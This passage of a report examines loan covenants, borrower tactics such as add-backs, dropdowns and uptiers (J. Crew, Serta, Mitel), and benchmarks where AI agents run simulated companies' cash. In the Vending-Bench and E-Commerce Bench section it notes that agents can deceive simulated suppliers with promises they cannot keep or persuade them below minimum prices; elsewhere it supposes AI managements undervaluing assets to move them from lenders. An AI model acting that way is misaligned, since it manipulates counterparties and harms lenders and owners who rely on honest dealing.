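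She also estimated that, for an average company, changing a covenant cost about $4 million, or 0.22% of its market value, compared with about $136 million, or 7.44%, for leaving the wrong party in control. These figures come from a model fitted to the data, in which the manager and lender always choose the contract that is best for the two of them together. The model does not include shareholders whose interests differ from the manager's, so it cannot show whether managers and lenders sometimes agree to something that harms the owners.

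Shareholders' returns are more direct evidence. In *Long-run Performance of Debt Renegotiations*, Xiang, Wang and Basu studied over 16,000 renegotiations. The borrowers' shares returned 13% more over the next three years than those of similar companies that had not renegotiated, and 20% more over five. The gains were largest after waivers and after changes to interest rates and financial covenants. Lenders may have agreed to changes for companies whose plans already looked good, in which case the waivers did not cause the gains. But if managers mostly used waivers to waste money, their shareholders should have done worse than others.

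Other evidence suggests that covenants bind borrowers less firmly. Roberts found that lenders set tight covenants at the start and that borrowers loosen them over time through renegotiation. Freudenberg and colleagues cite Denis and Wang (2014) for the similar finding that most renegotiations relax earlier limits. Luneva's result seems to conflict with these findings, possibly because she leaves out short waivers and changes to terms other than financial tests, where most of the loosening may happen. In theory, lenders may also ask for tight covenants because they expect to relax them once they know more.

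Lenders tighten terms after bad news and charge more after a breach, so they do not seem to loosen terms without getting something in return. It is less clear whether the commitment holds for owners, because none of these studies traces what borrowers did with the cash that a change in terms left them. In the data, a company that borrows more and pays the money to shareholders looks the same as one that keeps it.

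### Who gains from a waiver

Lenders lose from a renegotiation if their extra income doesn't cover their extra risk, so a high rate of renegotiation cannot show that borrowers gained at their lenders' expense. Suppose Marlow's lenders waive its breach and raise the margin by 0.17 percentage points, which brings them about $1.4 million over the remaining five years. If Marlow defaults, they recover 75% and lose $47.5 million. If the waiver raises the chance of default by two percentage points, compared with the stricter terms they could have demanded, it costs them $950,000 on average, so they gain. If it raises the chance by four points, it costs them $1.9 million, and part of Marlow's gain comes from them.

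Outsiders cannot observe those chances, but they can observe prices when both the loan and the shares trade. If both rise when a company announces a waiver, the waiver has probably created value. If the shares rise and the loan falls by a similar total amount, value has moved from lenders to shareholders. A fall in the loan's value alone is weak evidence of such a transfer. For example, private lenders whose borrowers switched to payment in kind valued those loans at an average of 92 cents on the dollar in the second quarter of 2026, down from almost 94 at the start of the year, but the borrowers' troubles may have caused both the switches and the lower values.

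If a borrower paid dividends or moved assets after getting a waiver, and its lenders then recovered less than lenders who had refused similar requests, that would also count against the borrower. For AI-run firms, it would be useful to compare them with human-run borrowers of the same size and risk. If AI managements paid less for waivers and then defaulted more often, their lenders would have good reason to think the AIs were out-negotiating them.

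## Case reports: borrowers who used the wording of a loan against their lenders

Most of the changes in the loan records began with a borrower asking its lenders for something. Some borrowers instead find a reading of the existing contract that their lenders had not expected and act on it, sometimes with the help of a few lenders who share the gains. Court rulings and market research describe several of these deals step by step. People ran all the companies, and most were short of cash, so the cases are better evidence of how far a management can stretch a contract than of what it does with surplus cash.

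### Add-backs

The simplest method changes only how the borrower measures its earnings. Suppose the company with the $500 million loan has to keep its debt at or below 6.0 times EBITDA, and its EBITDA falls from $100 million to $80 million. The ratio is now 6.25, which is a breach. Management then announces a plan to merge two factories, and the contract lets it add the expected savings back to EBITDA. The company needs an add-back of only $3.4 million to comply, but management estimates the savings at $10 million, which raises EBITDA under the contract to $90 million and lowers the ratio to 5.6.

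The company has no more cash than before, and it still owes $45 million in debt payments. But the lenders have lost their chance to question its plans or demand a spending cap in return for a waiver. If the same limit applies to new borrowing, the company can also borrow another $40 million, though its true earnings would not allow any.

The lenders find out later whether the savings were real. If EBITDA is still $80 million after a year, and the company has paid for its good projects and met its debt service and sweep, it owes $492.5 million, or 6.2 times EBITDA. It is then in breach unless management has new savings to forecast. A lender that kept a record of each forecast and the savings that followed could reject the next forecast, if the contract gave it that right. Buccola and Nini (2024), in *The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions*, list looser definitions of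 covenant measures among the ways borrowers gained freedom after the 2008 financial crisis. An AI management that overrates its own projects would probably overrate its savings too, even if it didn't mean to mislead anyone.

### J. Crew moves its brands

J. Crew's lenders had a first-lien loan, which gave them the first claim on the company's collateral, including its brands. The company also owed money on unsecured notes, which ranked behind the loan and would soon fall due. Buccola and Nini describe how, starting in December 2016, the company used exceptions in the loan agreement to put the noteholders ahead of the lenders.

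Loan contracts that limit "investments" usually count putting assets into a subsidiary as one, so J. Crew had to fit its transfer of brand rights to unrestricted subsidiaries within the baskets. A permitted transfer of this kind releases the lenders' claim on the asset, and an unrestricted subsidiary can borrow as much as anyone will lend against what it owns. J. Crew exchanged its old unsecured notes for new notes that had the first claim on the transferred brands. Its private equity owners kept their investment. Buccola and Nini call this kind of deal a dropdown.

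The size of the baskets should limit the damage, unless the borrower undervalues the assets it moves. In the contracts Buccola and Nini read that allowed unrestricted subsidiaries, the baskets a borrower could use for these transfers averaged 19% of the loan. The borrower usually values the assets itself, in good faith, though some contracts require an outside opinion. Brands are hard to value, and Buccola and Nini warn that a borrower might move $500 million of them through baskets meant to allow $100 million.

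Suppose the company with the $500 million loan is worth $400 million, including a brand worth $150 million. It also owes $100 million on unsecured notes. If it failed now, the lenders would collect the whole $400 million and the noteholders nothing. Its baskets total $95 million, and management values the brand at that amount. It moves the brand to an unrestricted subsidiary, which issues $100 million of new notes secured on the brand, and the noteholders swap their old notes for these. If the company then fails, the noteholders collect $100 million from the brand. The lenders get the other $50 million of its value and $250 million from the rest of the business, so they have lost $100 million without being asked for their consent.

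Lenders have sued over several dropdowns, including J. Crew's, but mostly over details specific to each case, and the parties have always settled. As of January 2024, Buccola and Nini knew of no ruling on whether the basic method is allowed, and they thought the contracts fairly clearly permitted it.

Few companies copied J. Crew until the pandemic, when five well-known ones carried out dropdowns between April and July 2020. *U.S. Liability Management Transactions* (2026), by Covenant Review, a research firm that analyses debt contracts, lists 31 dropdowns from J. Crew's to the end of 2025. Only about a third involved intellectual property such as brands, and the others moved whole businesses, real estate or other assets.

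### Serta Simmons splits its lenders

A company can also put new debt ahead of old by changing the contract, if enough lenders vote for it. Serta Simmons, a mattress maker, borrowed $1.95 billion in first-lien loans in 2016, and another $450 million that ranked second. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Serta Simmons Bedding, L.L.C* (2024), a federal appeals court's ruling on what followed, explains three features of the first-lien contract:

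- Serta had to divide every payment among its first-lien lenders in proportion to their loans, and changing this rule required the consent of every lender it affected.
- Serta and a simple majority of the lenders could change most other terms.
- As an exception to equal payment, Serta could buy back loans from some lenders only, either through an auction open to all of them or through "open market purchases". The contract set out the auction's rules in detail but never defined an open market purchase.

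By 2020 Serta was in trouble because its largest retail partner had restructured and the pandemic had closed more than half of Serta's factories. *In re Serta Simmons Bedding, LLC* (2026), a later ruling in the same dispute by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas, describes how two groups of lenders competed to refinance the company. One group, made up of investment firms including Angelo Gordon and Apollo, proposed a dropdown of Serta's intellectual property. The other, which included Eaton Vance and Invesco, had mostly bought its loans near full price in 2016 and first suggested an exchange open to every lender.

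Serta negotiated with both groups under confidentiality agreements, and the groups bid against each other over how much of Serta's debt they would forgive. An Eaton Vance representative testified that Serta had "all of the negotiating leverage", partly because the loan documents were "loose". Eaton Vance asked Apollo to help stop the "race to the bottom", but Apollo believed the confidentiality agreement prevented any real discussion.

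In June 2020 Serta chose the Eaton Vance group's deal, which now excluded the other lenders. Lenders holding just over half the first-lien loans voted with Serta to allow new debt that ranked ahead of the old. Some of them lent Serta $200 million, to be repaid first. The group then exchanged about $1.2 billion of old loans for $875 million of new ones, to be repaid second. To get around the rule on equal payment, the parties called the contract for the exchange an "Open Market Purchase and Cashless Exchange Agreement". Serta also promised to cover any losses the group suffered in court.

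The quoted price of the old first-lien loans fell about 25% on the announcement. Some of the excluded lenders offered $30 million to stop the deal, and the others refused. The day before closing, Serta's lawyers added the main excluded investors to a list of firms that could not buy its loans from other holders. Investors needed permission from the participating lenders to leave the list. Buccola and Nini call this type of deal an uptier.

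Serta got new cash and owed less in total, but it still had to make debt payments. The favoured first-lien lenders accepted 74 cents of new debt for each dollar of old, at more than double the old interest rate, so the interest on those loans rose by about half. The other lenders' loans ranked behind more than $1 billion of new debt.

### Two rulings on the same day

In 2023 a bankruptcy judge decided that "open market purchase" clearly covered Serta's exchange, but the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on 31 December 2024. According to Covenant Review's summary of the ruling, a company making an open market purchase has to buy in an actual open market, in this case the secondary market where investors trade loans, so a private deal with chosen lenders doesn't qualify. The auction clause supports this reading, because a company that could make private deals with whichever lenders it liked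 would have little use for an auction with detailed rules.

On the same day, a New York appeals court (the Appellate Division, First Department) decided *Ocean Trails CLO VII v MLN Topco Ltd* (2024), a case about the telephone systems company Mitel. In 2022 Mitel had done much the same thing as Serta. According to a post by Mitel's lawyers on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025), in both cases the company and a majority of its lenders amended the loan documents to authorise the new borrowing, and the majority exchanged its old loans for higher-ranking debt. The New York court rejected all of the minority's claims. Mitel's contract let the company purchase its loans from individual lenders and did not require it to buy them in an open market.

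Lenders to the two companies therefore had nearly the same promise of equal payment, and whether it protected them depended on the words "open market" in the exception. Neither court ruled on whether uptiers are generally lawful. Octus, a credit news service, quotes the conclusion of the Fifth Circuit that open-market exceptions "will often not justify an uptier", but notes that the court also said each contract has to be judged separately. The Fifth Circuit gave no opinion on whether a majority may vote to put the other lenders' loans behind new debt. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Fifth Circuit Pushes Back on Uptier Transactions in Serta* adds that the decision binds only courts in that circuit.

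Borrowers soon found ways around the Serta ruling. In one deal that Covenant Review describes, some of Better Health's lenders reportedly first agreed to extend the due date of their loans, which needed only their own consent and made them a separate class of lender. The company then gave the whole class higher-ranking debt in exchange for its loans. Because it treated everyone in the class equally, it could argue that it had kept the promise of equal payment. Some companies wrote different contracts. In 2025, 36% of new syndicated leveraged loans allowed privately negotiated buybacks or left out the phrase "open market purchase", up from 23% in 2024.

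Companies can also add votes by issuing new bonds. Incora, an aerospace supplier, needed two-thirds of certain bondholders to agree before it could release their collateral. In 2022 it reached two-thirds by issuing extra bonds to friendly investors, a step that needed only a simple majority. If friendly investors hold 60 bonds out of 100, for example, issuing them another 20 gives them 80 out of 120, which is two-thirds. A bankruptcy judge struck down part of the deal, but a district judge upheld it in December 2025. He wrote that the excluded investors could have bargained for protection, and that "This Court refuses to find any implied sacred rights." Those investors have appealed.

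Rulings in 2026 have gone better for excluded lenders. In January a New York judge allowed most of the claims against STG Logistics, a freight company, to proceed. Selendy Gay's *NY Court Denies Motion to Dismiss Excluded Lenders’ Claims in STG Logistics* (2026) reports that the judge declined to treat *Ocean Trails* as ruling out every claim that a borrower acted in bad faith. The firm represented the losing side in *Ocean Trails*, so it has reason to favor a narrow reading of that case. The two lenders who had refused the STG deal also complained that they now received interest only "at the will of STG". If they are right, a majority of lenders made even regular interest payments to the minority optional. STG filed for bankruptcy a week after the decision, so the claims may never reach a final ruling.

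In July the Texas bankruptcy court ordered the lenders who had joined Serta's uptier deal to compensate those left out. Aycock (2026), in *$400M Serta Ruling Offers Warning On Uptier Deal Risks*, puts the cost at about $400 million, the largest award so far in such a dispute, consisting of $261 million in damages plus six years of interest at 9%. Serta had already left the case. According to McDermott's *The Fifth Circuit Unravels Serta’s Uptier LME Transaction*, the Fifth Circuit had removed from Serta's bankruptcy plan its promise to cover the participating lenders' losses. Lenders now have more reason to hesitate before joining an uptier, although those left out of Serta's deal waited six years for a remedy.

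### How new loans changed

Buccola and Nini read 664 contracts for secured, widely syndicated loans made between January 2016 and June 2022 to see whether lenders had responded to these deals by closing the gaps in new contracts.

| Clause in new loans | Before | By mid-2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks uptiers in some way | About 40% (before Serta) | About 85% |
| Requires consent from every affected lender before a loan can rank behind new debt | About 10% (before Serta) | About 70% |
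| Bans unrestricted subsidiaries, which prevents dropdowns | About half (before J. Crew) | About half |
| Keeps important intellectual property out of unrestricted subsidiaries, where these are allowed | None (before J. Crew) | More than half |

Most of the contracts that blocked uptiers before Serta did so by accident, because they kept an older rule against the borrower buying back loans from selected lenders. After Serta, lenders deliberately added the protection, and within a year about 75% of new loans had it. Lenders responded much less to dropdowns. Borrowers could still create unrestricted subsidiaries as often as before, and their baskets were no smaller. Clauses protecting intellectual property were rare until the dropdowns of 2020, more than three years after J. Crew's.

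Buccola and Nini concluded that lenders can change contracts quickly when they want to, so the clauses that remain are probably worth having. Unrestricted subsidiaries can also be used to finance a new line of business separately from older ones. In 2016 Scientific Games, a gambling company, put its social gaming business into such subsidiaries to give the business room to grow, and it later sold a minority stake to the public. The evidence fits Buccola and Nini's explanation, but it also fits the possibility that lenders respond to the last deal that hurt them and miss the next. Intellectual property clauses would not have stopped most of the dropdowns on Covenant Review's list.

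A clause against uptiers can also fail to prevent one. Covenant Review finds that some of these clauses apply only when all or nearly all of the collateral is at stake, and many make an exception if the borrower offers the higher-ranking debt to all affected lenders. That offer can be on much worse terms than the leading lenders get. Buccola and Nini predicted that deals favoring some lenders at others' expense would become rare as contracts with the new clauses replaced older ones, but such deals are not yet rare.

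Covenant Review counted 14 liability management exercises in 2020, one in 2021, 30 in 2023, 49 in 2024 and 47 in 2025. Of the 2025 deals, 37 included an uptier. *Distressed Debt Legal Insights* (2026), by Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises on such deals, uses the same count but describes 2025 as slower than 2024. Covenant Review is probably right to treat the two years as equal, since deciding which deals to count is partly a matter of judgement. In January 2026, Covenant Review's sister company listed 50 borrowers that might soon attempt such a deal, compared with 51 a year earlier.

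### Rescue or transfer

A company that owes more than it is worth may need new money, but a new lender who ranks behind the existing ones expects to lose, so the company can sell only debt that ranks ahead of theirs. A bankruptcy court can authorise such debt, but bankruptcy is expensive. Buccola and Nini therefore argue that the main difference between bankruptcy and deals that create this debt outside it may be the absence of a judge, which could be good or bad. The Fifth Circuit also listed benefits of these deals for borrowers, including new money and less trouble from lenders who hold out for a better offer.

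Suppose a company owes $500 million to a group of lenders and will be worth $300 million without new money. An outside investor will lend it $50 million if that loan ranks first. Lenders holding 60% of the old debt can approve this, and they may also vote to rank their own loans ahead of the other lenders' loans.

| $ million | No new money | All old loans rank equally | Majority ranks ahead | Majority ranks ahead, money mostly wasted |
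|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | 300 | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| New lender receives | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Majority receives (owed 300) | 180 | 210 | 300 | 270 |
| Minority receives (owed 200) | 120 | 140 | 50 | 0 |

The second column shows the outcome that defenders of these deals describe, in which new money that ranks first saves a viable business and every lender gains. In the third column the business is just as well off, but the majority lenders take all of the gain and a further $70 million from the minority.

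The last column matters most for owners who use debt to restrain managers. The company spends $50 million and becomes only $20 million more valuable, so the project loses $30 million. If all the old lenders ranked equally, they would get $270 million instead of $300 million and would refuse the deal. But the majority gets all $270 million, $90 million more than it would without the deal, so it votes yes. In Hart and Moore's model, debt stops bad projects because new lenders can't get ahead of old ones. Here the manager can fund one by letting some of the old lenders take from the others.

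Buccola and Nini suggest a rule that would keep most of the benefit by letting a majority approve higher-ranking debt only if every lender could take part on equal terms. Since 2023, most uptiers have given all lenders some kind of offer. But in many of them, according to Covenant Review, lenders outside the leading group had to accept larger losses or a lower rank, and those who refused sometimes lost their cash interest.

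Covenant Review traced 148 companies that had carried out liability management exercises, and 37 of them (25%) later filed for bankruptcy. This doesn't show whether the deals worked. Some of the companies would have filed sooner without a deal, and more may still file, because about 80 of the deals date from 2023 and 2024 and market participants expect a deal to give a company four more years at most. Mitel's lenders won their case, but the company went bankrupt in March 2025. Holders of its newest, highest-ranking loan could expect to recover about 10 cents on the dollar, while everyone else got less than one cent.

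Covenant Review reports data from the credit rating agency Fitch on what first-lien lenders recovered from companies that left bankruptcy. In 2024 they recovered 44% on average where the company had carried out such a deal before bankruptcy and 48% where it had not. In the first half of 2025 the figures were 9% and 58%, but the 9% comes from only two companies, and both had business problems that did more harm than the deals. The difference between lenders to the same company is clearer. At Hornblower, a cruise operator, lenders who had moved up in rank expected to recover everything, while the others expected about 15%.

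Lenders have tried to protect themselves by signing cooperation agreements, in which they promise to negotiate only as a group. Some borrowers are challenging these agreements. The cable company Optimum sued its lenders in November 2025, claiming that their agreement breaks antitrust law. The same month, it disclosed a loan to one of its subsidiaries under which any lender who joins such an agreement loses its right to repayment. Investors have rejected nearly every milder version of this clause in other loans.

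### What each deal needed

All these deals depended on long contracts whose exceptions interacted in ways the lenders had not thought through. J. Crew's lenders had accepted baskets for investments and a separate rule on unrestricted subsidiaries, and the danger came from combining the two. Serta's lenders had a strong promise of equal payment, but one of its exceptions contained an undefined phrase. A borrower with a short contract, no unrestricted subsidiaries and no right to buy back loans selectively could not have done either deal.

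The deals also needed people who could read the loan contracts closely. Serta hired an investment bank, and its parent set up a finance committee, but the plans came from lenders. Angelo Gordon designed its dropdown in-house, and the Eaton Vance group brought Serta the uptier. A management doesn't have to find a gap in a contract if investors will point one out. AI agents may also be good at finding gaps, and experiments with rules and contracts can test this directly. Lenders could use the same tools. Ropes & Gray expects AI to help predict these deals by spotting companies under strain before they run out of cash.

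A borrower usually needs somebody to finance the deal. An add-back is the easiest of these methods for an AI management to use because it needs no one else's help. A dropdown requires a lender willing to take the transferred assets as security, though no existing lender has to agree. An uptier requires a majority of the existing lenders to make a deal with the borrower at the expense of the rest, and Serta's case shows that lenders will do this when they fear that the others will make such a deal first.

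A new AI-run firm that borrows from one bank has no group of lenders to divide, and Buccola and Nini left single-lender loans out of their study for that reason. Small loans in their sample were also stricter, with 78% of the smallest quarter ruling out dropdowns entirely, compared with 26% of the largest quarter. A growing firm would probably lose some of these protections as it moved to larger loans with more lenders.

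Marlow already borrows from a syndicate, so its agents could try either method if the full contract allowed it. Its limit on investments is only $5 million, but if the agents value the assets themselves, they could decide that a $30 million patent is worth $5 million and move it out of the lenders' reach. An independent valuation of any asset that leaves the group would prevent this, as long as the valuer doesn't rely on the agents' figures.

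## Experiments: AI agents managing the cash of simulated companies

People made every decision recorded in the company records, loan files and court cases. To see how an AI manager treats cash, researchers have put AI agents in charge of simulated companies. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) made agents chief financial officer of a consumer lending company for 11 simulated years. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had them run a software startup for 500 days, and *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had them run online shops for a year.

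The results depend on the goal the agent is given. An agent told to finish with as much cash as possible is following instructions when it hoards, so a large bank balance isn't evidence that it would engage in empire building.

| Simulation | Goal | Fixed charges | Can the company borrow? | Can it pay its owners? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseArena | Never run out of cash, then finish with high revenue and cash | Interest and repayments on whatever it borrows | Yes, but the lender can refuse | No |
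| CEO-Bench | Most cash after 500 days | Server capacity, at a level the agent chooses | No | No |
| E-Commerce Bench | Most money at the end of the year | ¥60 to ¥130 a day for each open shop | No | No |

None of the three has covenants.

### An AI finance chief that can borrow

In EnterpriseArena, which Han and colleagues published in March 2026, the company starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 customers who owe it about $10,000 each, and no debt. Each month the agent takes one action. It can close the books to get up-to-date accounts, ask investors for money, or do nothing. Market conditions follow real figures from 2015 to 2025 with the dates disguised. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

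An agent that needs money can borrow or sell shares. Debt is easier to get, but the company must pay interest and eventually repay the principal. Shares require no monthly payments, but each successful sale makes the next one a quarter less likely to succeed. In both cases, investors supply 70 to 100% of the amount requested, and the money takes one to six months to arrive.

The lender's answer depends on credit markets and on L, the company's debt divided by its equity. The company's own debt makes no difference until L passes 0.5. Above that, the simulator multiplies the chance of getting a loan by

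1 − 1.5 × (L − 0.5)

When debt is 0.8 times equity, the chance of getting a new loan falls to 55% of what it would be for a company with little debt, and the interest rate rises by 1.5 percentage points. At about 1.17 times equity, the chance reaches zero. The formula does not depend on what the agent plans to do with the money. As in Hart and Moore's model, existing debt limits new borrowing, so a company that owes little can finance a worthless project.

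Han and colleagues told the agent that its main objective was to "ensure long-term solvency by maintaining a positive cash position at all times". A surviving company's score is five times its last year's revenue, plus its cash, minus $5,000 for each request for information, with no deduction for debt. An agent that borrowed $10 million near the end and left it in the bank would raise its score by almost $10 million. The score would thus reward borrowing even when managers keep the proceeds, in which case Jensen thought debt doesn't restrain them.

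Only 16% of the AI runs lasted all 11 years. The table gives average results for each model in March 2026.

| Finance chief | Runs that survived | Average months survived | Shares sold, $ million | Debt raised, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | 100% | 131 | 131.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 117 | 70.5 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 96 | 39.3 | 22.6 |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 69 | 30.4 | 42.6 |
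| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 69 | 25.9 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20% | 68 | 20.5 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 63 | 23.0 | 8.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0% | 50 | 9.1 | 0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0% | 50 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 43 | 0 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0% | 43 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 38 | 0 | 0 |

Han and colleagues ran most models five times, so a single run changes a model's survival rate by 20 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% survival rate seems to come from two runs, because five runs can't produce 50% and the spread of its results fits two. *Procedural Graphs* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later ran the same model 50 times, and it survived in 6% of the runs.

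On average, the models raised about twice as much by selling shares as by borrowing. GLM-5 borrowed the most and Qwen3.5-397B borrowed nothing, yet each survived one run in five. The average and spread of the two human experts' borrowing imply that one borrowed about $152 million and the other nothing, and both survived. The amounts borrowed can't show whether the models were wary of debt, because an agent that goes bankrupt early has fewer months to borrow.

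The timing of the agents' requests for money mattered more. The human experts built up cash in the first 20 months, while markets were favourable. Most AI runs failed between months 40 and 60, after conditions had worsened. In Lu and colleagues' runs, raising money well before it was needed was also associated with survival in all four models tested.

### Agents that stopped looking

GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of its months. In the run that Han and colleagues describe, it read the accounts in the first month and worked out that new lending would drain the company's cash. It then ran a forecast on default assumptions, which showed cash rising, and dropped the concern. Cash rose to $40.3 million in month 24, fell to $1.9 million by month 34, recovered to about $15 million, and then fell again. In month 58 the agent called its cash healthy at $6.3 million, which was the previous month's figure,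 and decided to avoid "unnecessary fundraising dilution or debt". The actual balance was $0.55 million, and the company failed the next month.

In one run, Qwen3.5-397B made 45 cash forecasts but never closed the books. It first asked for money in month 33, when the company had $261,000 left. Even a successful request would have taken at least a month to bring in cash.

Neither agent was growing its company for the sake of size. A loan covenant would have helped GPT-5.4's company more than fixed debt payments, which would have made it fail sooner. If a loan had required the company to keep $5 million in the bank, it would have breached that covenant by month 34, about two years before it failed, and the lender could have asked the questions that the agent had stopped asking.

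Lu and colleagues tried written guidance instead. They gave agents a map of the steps in the job, with notes on when to take each one and what to avoid. Before each action, a second call to the model turned the relevant part of the map into advice. Guided agents ran forecasts and checked the markets before deciding on financing.

| Model | Survived without guidance | Survived with guidance |
|---|---|---|
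| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 58% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 34% |

With 50 runs in each group, only Gemini's gain is too large to attribute to chance. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues had a model revise the guidance over ten rounds, and survival rose from 0 to 17 of 20 test runs. This is good evidence that an AI manager's handling of cash depends heavily on its instructions, but weaker evidence of what an agent would do in a real recession, because the agents were tested on the same simulator they practised on.

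The best managers in EnterpriseArena, the human experts, hoarded cash. They raised $207 million on average and finished with $137 million in the bank, which made up 90% of their score. Some of this cash protected the company from the downturn, and owners might well have approved of holding it then. But the agent has no way to return money when the danger passes, so the results don't show whether the cash was a sensible reserve or money the owners should have had back.

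### A startup that ends as a bank balance

CEO-Bench, from June 2026, starts its agent with $1 million and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and negotiates with business customers. It has to infer how satisfied customers are from sales, cancellations and social media posts. The company goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy.

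| Model, June 2026 | Bankrupt runs, out of 3 | Final cash in best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | $75,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | $71,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | $44,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,000 |

No other model finished above $65,000, and four went bankrupt every time. Only three models ever finished with more money than they started with. Three models never went bankrupt but slowly lost most of their money.

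Claude Fable 5 succeeded by spending on advertising, development and capacity, and in its best run its cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30. It put 88% of its development budget into improvements for particular groups of customers, which competitors in the simulation copy more slowly, and it was still revising its plans near the end. Claude Opus 4.7 chose early on to spend less, wait and protect its cash, and it ended its best run with 7% of the cash it started with. An owner who judged the two by their cash in the first month would have chosen the less successful one.

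GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 won many customers early and then let them go. Sol had none left by day 420, and Opus 4.8 lost its last ones around the middle of the run. After that, each company had little besides cash. This is close to the situation Jensen described, in which a company with nothing worth investing in should return its cash to shareholders. But the agents were following instructions. Chen and colleagues counted only the cash held on the last day, so customers who would have stayed longer added nothing to the result. A real owner could have sold the company with its customers, or taken the cash out months earlier.

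GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million at one point, but two of its runs ended in bankruptcy and the third ended with $33,000, so it lost nearly all of that money whichever run reached the peak. If a loan payment had taken half of the peak balance, investors would have kept about $3.3 million that the agent went on to lose. The payment might also have caused an earlier bankruptcy, and Chen and colleagues don't say how much of the loss came from poor spending and how much from competitors or the economy.

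A fixed set of rules did better than every model, finishing with $15.8 million. It charged constant prices, concentrated on one group of customers and stopped optional spending when cash fell to $100,000. This spending floor is rather like a covenant that restricts a company in trouble, but it probably didn't produce the result, since a floor of $300,000 gave the same final balance. The comparison also favors the rules. Chen and colleagues picked the best of 24 versions after testing them on the same random events, and the rules used the simulator's figures for which advertising worked best, which the agents had to discover.

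An agent with debt payments needs to know how much cash it will have on the due date. Every week, Chen and colleagues asked each agent to predict its cash four weeks ahead. In the first weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three of the models that went bankrupt in every run. A lender could run this test before making a loan and repeat it afterwards without waiting for a missed payment.

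These scores will probably be out of date soon. Claude Opus 4.8's best run ended with 34 times as much money as Opus 4.7's best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol's best run ended with 340 times as much as GPT-5.5's. The scores also depend on the software used to run the model. Fable 5 and Sol both did worse when Chen and colleagues ran them inside commercial coding tools, where they took fewer steps per simulated day.

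### Bills that fall due every day

The charges in E-Commerce Bench are more like debt payments. The agent starts with ¥100,000 and can run up to four shops. Each shop costs between ¥60 and ¥130 a day, so keeping one open for a year uses 22% to 47% of the starting money. The simulator takes these charges from the bank account every morning before it counts any sales. The run ends if the balance is negative for ten days in a row.

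Money from a sale waits nine days in escrow and then moves to an account on the shopping platform, where it stays until the agent transfers it to the bank. An agent that sells at a profit but forgets the transfer can therefore go bankrupt while its money is still in the platform account. A bank that collected debt payments automatically would miss this money too, unless it could also draw on the platform account.

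In 2026, Fan and colleagues tested 18 models five times each, and four went bankrupt in some runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ending the year with an average of ¥1,431,425, about 14 times its starting money. The best model with public weights was Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, with ¥416,252. Its developer, Alibaba, also built the benchmark.

An agent that can't afford a shop can close it to stop the charge, but a borrower can't simply cancel its interest payments. So these runs show whether agents can keep up with regular bills, but not how they behave when they can't cancel the bills and their only other choices are to sell something, ask for relief or default.

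Vending-Bench, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, also charges its agent a daily fee, here for running a vending machine. Chen and colleagues reported in June 2026 that in the second version, which covers a simulated year, Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into an average of about $5,700 over five runs. Its balance grew fairly steadily once it had found suppliers and products that worked. The final balance shows that the agent could afford the fee, but not whether it ever paid late.

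Language models play the suppliers in Vending-Bench, which dishonest agents can exploit. Chen and colleagues point out that such a supplier can reward an agent for promises the agent could never realistically keep. Fan and colleagues warn that a persuasive agent can talk a simulated supplier into selling below its own minimum price. In their simulation, fixed rules set the prices and a language model only puts the decisions into words. A bank that lets a language model decide on covenant waivers has the same weakness, and it could also use fixed rules to make those decisions.

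### The same company with and without a loan

None of these simulations can test Jensen's prediction that debt makes managers pay out cash they would otherwise waste. A test would need a company with more cash than its good projects need, an agent with a reason to overspend, and a way to pay investors.

An experiment could use the mature company with the $500 million loan, which earns $100 million a year and has $30 million of good projects. Suppose the simulator also offers it $40 million of bad projects, which return half of what they cost. The agent is told to raise sales, so it funds every project it can pay for, starting with the good ones, and pays investors only what it must. As before, the loan requires $45 million of debt service and then a sweep of 50% of the cash left after all spending on projects.

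| First year, $ million | Paid to investors | Spent on bad projects | Value lost | Cash left with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loan | 0 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Loan, and the company keeps the $500 million | 45 | 40 | 20 | 485 |
| Loan, and the $500 million goes to the owners | 45 | 25 | 12.5 | 0 |
| The same, with a $30 million limit on project spending | 57.5 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |

These are predictions for an agent that spends whenever it can. A company that keeps the loan should waste as much as one that never borrowed, because its agent can still afford every bad project. If the company pays the loan out to its owners, waste should fall by only $15 million, since the agent can spend the remaining cash before the sweep applies. The spending limit should prevent the remaining waste. If real agents behaved much the same in all four cases, debt would not be restraining them.

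Each case should also have a second group of agents, instructed to earn as much as possible for the owners and to pay out cash the company can't use. If they paid out just as much without a loan, clear instructions would limit cash as well as debt does, without the risk of default. The simulator should also vary the company's earnings so that researchers can count the good projects that companies with debt give up in bad years.

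An experiment in which AI agents manage the cash of simulated companies would be easier to interpret than company records, because its designer can assign debt at random and knows what each project is worth.

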